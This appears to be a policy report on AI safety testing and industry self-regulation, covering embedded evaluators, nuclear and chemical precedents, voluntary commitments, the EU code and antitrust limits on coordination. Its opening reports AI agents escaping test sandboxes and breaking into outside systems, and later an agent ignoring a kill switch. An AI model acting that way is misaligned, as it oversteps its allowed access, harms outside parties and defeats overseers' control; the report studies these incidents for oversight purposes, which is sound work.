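On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to check the records of its own tests, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

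Those three cases happened in a test environment that an outside organisation ran. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full ability. The models were told they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. Anthropic had monitored some of its high-risk tests as they ran, but generally read only a sample of the records afterwards.

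Other testers had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test where it was meant to have internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had seen its models go beyond the limits of a test. Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had reached external companies during tests run by Irregular. METR reported at the end of August that a first search of its own tests had found no evidence of its agents hacking anyone.

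Anthropic stopped all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models while it worked on better protection. It paused its own tests only briefly, so for part of the summer it was probably the only one checking how well those models could hack. By 31 August it had allowed outside tests to resume. A developer whose models had just done real damage could therefore decide by itself when independent testing stopped and resumed. Anthropic had a good reason for the pause, because continuing the tests could have harmed more outsiders, but the pause also left its newest models with less independent scrutiny.

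Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Run the tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
- Make sure the task is solvable, because a model that can't solve it may look for a way around it.
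- Give the model explicit limits, phrased as instructions instead of descriptions of the test.
- Monitor the model continuously and stop it if it breaks a limit.

These precautions make sense, but they take up scarce testing time. An evaluator that has ten working days with a model and spends three of them on these checks loses 30% of its time. OpenAI had already published its own advice to evaluators in May, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), and an evaluator that works for several companies may have to satisfy each one separately. The developers could reduce this loss by agreeing on one set of requirements.

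Irregular's role shows the danger of several developers depending on one provider. If a provider uses the same test environment for several customers, a single mistake can expose all of them, and they may all need to suspend testing at once. They can't easily switch, because a replacement needs the right skills, a contract and strong security. But a provider that repairs the fault for one customer can repair it for the others. Spreading the work over many small testers would limit the damage from any one mistake, but each tester would have to find and fix its own mistakes.

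### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, following a similar promise from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

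Anthropic had softened its position by 15 October, when it announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can object in public without revealing what was removed.

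Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. METR has the highest, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire followed on 16 November. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. The table shows the main terms, several of which come from documents quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

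| Evaluator and developer | Size of the work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic approves publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff comments need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in the first phase | Narrower than METR had proposed |
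| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's agreements cover useful subjects. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether anyone would detect models doing so. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, though its second assessment, on monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope. But thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of having evaluators inside.

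These arrangements take people away from other work, at least at first. METR's six people at Anthropic are more than 12% of its staff. Apollo's team will spend about 104 person-weeks at OpenAI. The October exercise on OpenAI's monitoring took two people three weeks, so 104 person-weeks would be enough for about 17 such exercises, if the people had the right skills.

Secrecy rules can make it harder for evaluators to share what they learn. METR's other researchers can't see the work of the team inside Anthropic, even if they work with Anthropic on something else, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have also discussed barring people from working inside two developers at the same time. Under such a rule, METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need two separate teams and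 couldn't quickly move people between them in an emergency.

The overall supply of safety testing may still grow. Faculty brings people from a large consultancy into the field, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A person inside a company may learn more in a week than an outsider who shares a slow connection with several other groups. Whether other developers benefit depends on what the evaluators can publish and on whether METR and Apollo hire enough people to replace those they have committed. It is too early to tell, since the first agreements are only a few weeks old.

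### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies have pooled their inspections for more than 40 years. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the other companies realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

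INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, made up of INPO staff and engineers and managers on loan from other plants, spends about two weeks watching how people do their jobs. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the chief executives hear each other's results at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, found that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly motivated them to improve.

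A plant can't avoid an inspection by claiming to be busy, and each company contributes people as well as money. This settles who inspects and when, two questions AI developers have left open. INPO's members also come close to meeting several of Ostrom's principles, since they monitor each other and respond to a bad result in stages.

INPO also has the backing of more powerful organizations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can fine a plant or close it. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can cost a company money even if the public never hears of it.

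The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why this backing matters. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the plant was losing money. INPO told the owner's directors that the recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

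American reactors became far more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 but fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Average output rose from 56% of the maximum in 1980 to about 90% in 2002. These improvements weren't all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and companies learned from experience. Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in years of inspections.

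AI developers would find this scheme hard to copy. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s had their own territories and rarely competed for customers, so they lost little by showing each other their methods. An AI developer that let in a rival's engineers would risk losing its most valuable secrets. Reactors also change slowly, and experienced inspectors largely agree on what a well-run plant looks like, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to test. American AI developers need no federal licence to release a model, so the government would have less power to act on a bad report from their peers.

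A similar body for AI could still use permanent inspectors instead of rivals' employees, and give them a timetable that no developer controls. It would need reliable funding and some consequence for a developer that refused an inspection.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without those consequences. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Canadian chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main US trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. But they reported on their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the programme had no explicit penalties for falling short.

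In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the promises worked. They used the toxic emissions records that American factories have had to file with the federal government since 1987, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Because large factories usually pollute more than small ones, they compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. A factory that emitted 130 units when they expected 100 was dirtier than average for its type, and if its emissions later fell to 110, it had improved.

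Members' factories improved more slowly than those of other companies. King and Lenox concluded that some firms had probably joined for the reputation without making much effort, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Members may have differed from other firms in unrecorded ways, so the comparison can't prove that joining slowed their improvement.

Later work on the same programme supports part of this finding. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants polluted about 16% more than similar non-members' plants, after adjusting for toxicity. But their companion study found that membership substantially reduced industrial accidents. Both results could be right, because an accident destroys a company's own equipment and can injure its own workers, while much of the harm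 from routine pollution falls on other people. The trade association later required members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors.

If AI developers behave like the chemical companies, they may test carefully for failures that would embarrass them or damage their products, and less carefully for dangers that mostly threaten others. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than chemical companies, so it is harder for one to go unnoticed. Responsible Care also dealt mainly with how companies managed their factories, and its members didn't have to share a small number of testers.

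King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' promises because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. For AI testing, nobody keeps a comparable record of how many evaluator-days each developer used, which requests it refused and what the evaluators found.

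## AI companies' commitments and the laws behind them

Outsiders have to judge AI companies' safety promises mainly by what the companies publish. The first large set came in July 2023, when seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for serious dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

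At the time, the Biden administration said it was moving urgently on regulation, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until rules on the same subjects took effect. But there was no agreed rule, date or trigger, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments stayed in place. After the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only some explicitly agreed, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

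### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It counts only evidence that each company had published itself by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, then settled the rest with their co-authors. The companies' average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

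The 16 companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so weak protection would be a serious failing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each with evidence for two of the three practices that Wang and colleagues looked for.

These scores may understate what companies do. A company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. If a company does 24 of the 30 things but has published evidence for only 15, it scores 50% instead of 80%. Several signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

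The method is generous in other places. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that make no such models got full marks. Palantir, a data-analysis company, met 11 of the 30 indicators, but four of those were for labelling. Without the labelling indicators, it would have met 7 of 26, or 27% instead of 37%. Meta earned a point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

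Companies can also satisfy a vague promise with a weak programme. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards to people who found flaws, as they had promised, but excluded jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported this in 2024 and concluded that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments.

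Comparisons between companies are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have behaved better, but they may also have had more staff to write reports, or the questions may have suited them because they build the most advanced models.

The scores have no baseline either. Some companies would have tested their models without any promise to the White House, so a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly six months after making a commitment, partly to show what it led them to do differently. Their evidence ends just before the change of administration, so it can't show whether companies did less once federal rules became unlikely.

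### The Seoul commitments and the dropped pause pledge

The promises companies made at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were closer to restraint. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and faced no penalty for crossing them.

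The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of independent experts, counted 12 companies that had published or updated such a framework in 2025, so most of the 20 signatories probably did publish something. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. None scored above 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. The low scores suggest that companies left themselves a lot of freedom, but they don't show that any company broke its Seoul commitments, because SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text.

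A company can also rewrite its framework when a promise becomes burdensome. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

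The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on, because, like any of the six developers in the earlier example, it would only make itself worse off by holding back alone. But the new condition removes the restraint when the race is closest. If two developers with this policy are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are.

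Companies still pause work briefly after something goes wrong. OpenAI paused testing in September 2026 after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Such a pause protects the company from further accidents and embarrassment, so it is weak evidence that the company would hold back for the benefit of others.

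### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest example of a voluntary scheme backed by law. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different kinds of task. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every company that supplies such models in Europe to document them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires suppliers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

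These duties are broad, and Article 56 provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, subject to a vote by a committee of national officials, if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate.

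The drafters missed their original deadline of 2 May and published the code on 10 July. The Commission declared it adequate on 1 August. Without an adequate code, the Commission could have started writing its own rules the next day. Companies would have had less say over those rules, which gave them a reason to help produce a code the Commission would accept. It is hard to know how much this influenced them, since they also wanted guidance on duties that were about to begin.

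Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act required.

Meta still has to obey the AI Act, because the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 and not from the code. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this by other means. In Dawson and Segerson's model, a firm that stays out of an agreement escapes all the costs while the others meet the target, whereas under the AI Act a company that doesn't sign the code avoids only the code's particular methods.

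Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these duties, whether intentionally or through negligence. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

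This arrangement is much firmer than the EU's gas fallback, which required a vote by the governments it would bind. The Commission can investigate and fine a developer without other developers' approval. But it has had the power to fine for only a few months and may be reluctant to use it against large American companies. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

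The code commits signatories to independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models, but exempts a developer that has searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. That developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risks are acceptable. The exemption is reasonable for a single company, which can't create evaluators by itself. But if many developers want tests at the same time, more of them will qualify for the exemption, and independent testing will shrink when the most new models need it.

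The code and the AI Act require companies to test, report on and protect their models, but neither limits how much compute or evaluator time a company can use. They therefore tell us more about compulsory contributions than about restraint.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The American accord has no such law behind it. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company should have four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, officials and the six companies met and agreed on dates for each layer, according to CNA (2026).

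| Layer | Purpose | Agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
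| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it has no penalties and that no federal agency supervises it. There are no rules on who can be an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or whether anyone has to publish the results. On future law, the signatories said only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

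Supporters value the flexibility of this approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation, though he finds gaps in it. AI changes quickly, and a law that specified every safeguard could soon become outdated. A general duty to have controls and let outsiders test them would probably last longer. This is a reason to make rules flexible, but a flexible rule can still be compulsory, as the EU's is.

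The accord also changed the administration's position on outside auditors. Officials had been suspicious of the groups best qualified to test AI models because many of their staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the endorsement of outside auditors as a shift. Hiring METR or Apollo Research now carries less political risk for a company because the president has publicly recommended outside evaluation.

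Critics object that the wording commits the companies to very little. One of them is a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body that can impose conditions on foreign investments. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, this critic notes that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The only firm commitment, worded with "will", is to meet regularly to set standards.

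This reading is slightly too harsh. The accord ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The December dates also make parts of the accord verifiable, such as whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. But a company could meet that date by hiring an obliging auditor and giving it little access. The accord would still fail the CFIUS test of effectiveness, because nothing in it makes a dangerous but profitable launch less attractive.

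AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* goes further and claims that every signatory already had all four layers. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* also says the commitments add little to existing ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to bring in outside evaluators. But the December schedule sets a deadline for hiring an auditor, which suggests that not all six companies already had a suitable one. If the accord has any effect, it will probably be on the companies that had done least.

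The accord doesn't cover companies that haven't signed it. Representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), but none of the three companies signed. Chinese developers are also outside the accord, and no American promise could bind them.

### Punishing broken promises

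The accord has no penalties, but its supporters point to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that announces a safeguard it doesn't have may be doing that. On this argument, a voluntary promise would become enforceable once a company made it publicly.

The FTC would have a stronger case over the December dates than over the accord itself. It could show that a company had claimed to have an auditor and had none, but it would struggle to show that a company didn't "believe" it "should" have one. For a first offence, the agency can usually only order a company to change its behaviour, with fines if the company breaks the order. By then, the model may have been on sale for a year or more.

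Recent policy makes the threat of FTC enforcement uncertain. In July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review its cases so that they would not unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, a company whose software could write fake customer reviews, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But it still pursues companies' false claims about their AI products. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* also describes this difference in treatment. A false claim about a safety audit would be the kind of claim the agency still pursues.

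The FTC is also investigating several leading developers after the summer's incidents, and a new White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). These efforts may worry companies more than the accord does. But they concern harm and deception, so they wouldn't apply to a company that quietly used more than its share of evaluators' time.

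Punishing companies for broken promises also gives them a reason to promise less. This problem is worse under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer decides most of what its framework contains, so a company that has promised to pause under certain conditions can reduce its legal risk by removing the promise.

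Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than eight weeks after California's law took effect. Competition is enough to explain the decision, and there is no evidence that the law played a part. Still, any company reviewing its framework now has to consider that a strict promise carries a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. Legislators could address this by setting minimum requirements for what companies must promise.

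### Would the United States impose a rule?

The accord can work like a voluntary target with a fallback only if companies expect a law if they neglect the accord and no law if they behave well. Neither expectation seems likely at the federal level. Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on pre-release access to models, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. House Speaker Mike Johnson prefers voluntary commitments.

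Pressure weakened Trump's executive order on AI before he signed it in June 2026. A draft in May would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. Trump delayed signing after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The final order asks companies for only about a month of access (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). In Glachant's model, lobbying weakens the law and therefore the voluntary agreement that depends on it.

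In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Eastland, however, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Another serious incident could therefore change what Congress is willing to pass. A law prompted by an accident at one company would bind every AI company, including those that had kept all their commitments. Careful companies can't make such a law less likely, because they can't prevent accidents at their rivals.

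State laws are more believable because some have already passed. California has laws on safety frameworks and outside verifiers, and Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. These laws give companies a reason to prepare, for example by looking for an auditor now. However, they apply even to companies that restrain themselves voluntarily, so they aren't fallbacks. The penalties can also be small relative to revenue. The main duties in California's safety-framework law apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

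The federal government has also been trying to override state AI laws. A bill in Congress would have banned their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. Trump then issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The order cannot repeal a state law, but a company that expects a court to suspend Illinois's audits has less reason to prepare for them, and lawsuits can take years even when the state wins.

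AI Central notes that the accord's signatories spent September calling for binding federal oversight of companies like themselves, and that OpenAI dropped its opposition to California's safety bills. It suspects they plan to shut out competitors, because large companies already have safety teams and auditors, while smaller companies would have to start paying for them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has made a similar accusation.

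A company that asks for a law while racing its rivals may be sincere. Each of the six developers in the earlier example gains by overusing the pool, but all of them would be better off if everyone held back. They could therefore support a mandatory limit and still overuse the pool until they got one.

Both explanations can be true of the same company, and the details of a bill would help to distinguish them. A developer that mainly wants everyone to hold back should accept a limit that restricts it as much as its rivals. One that mainly wants protection from competitors will favour rules with high fixed costs, such as expensive certification for every model, regardless of size. In either case, a company has no reason to meet a voluntary target just to avoid a law it wants.

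### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

AI companies that agree with each other to hold back may be breaking the law. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement to produce less much like an agreement to raise prices, since both hurt customers. They could see an agreement to release models more slowly as an agreement to produce less. People who suffer losses from an illegal agreement can sue for three times the amount.

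AI companies face a real legal risk if they coordinate. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" together, but warned that this could in effect breach antitrust law unless the government issued "a narrow waiver". According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have since been sued for allegedly agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. A lawsuit doesn't show that they agreed to this, and public statements in favour of slowing down are not a contract, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to object to any meeting about pace.

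Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society could not defend its ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A court would give a similar answer to AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety.

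Courts and regulators have good reason to be wary of cooperation between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers held legitimate technical meetings, but they also used them to agree not to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI companies that meet to set testing standards could likewise agree on the cheapest tests that would inconvenience none of them.

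Without a waiver, each company can delay its own model, and an evaluator can decide for itself whose model to test first. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law, and they can usually share test methods as long as this doesn't become a way of limiting output. Legal difficulties arise when developers promise each other to postpone launches until the evaluators have finished, which is the form of restraint that would do most to relieve a shortage of testers.

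The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord may have given the companies some protection from lawsuits, because they agreed with the president to meet regularly about standards. If so, the commitment to meet could be the most important part of the accord. The protection is probably weak, though. The president's signature may make the Justice Department less likely to sue, but it doesn't change the statute or stop private plaintiffs from suing. A business review letter, in which the department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, has the same limits.

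Congress can give firmer protection, as it did in 1975, when it gave oil companies a defence against antitrust claims for helping to carry out the International Energy Agency's emergency plans for oil shortages. The defence covered only actions under an approved agreement, and the law provided for government supervision and records of the companies' meetings. A similar law could let AI developers agree on a testing timetable, with an official present and the minutes published, while discussions of prices and customers remained illegal.

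A mandatory limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If a law required every developer to wait for an evaluator's report before launching, developers wouldn't need to make an agreement with their rivals. Companies in other countries could still launch without waiting, however, and American developers would risk violating antitrust law if they made a private deal with them, because that law can cover agreements with foreign companies that affect the American market.
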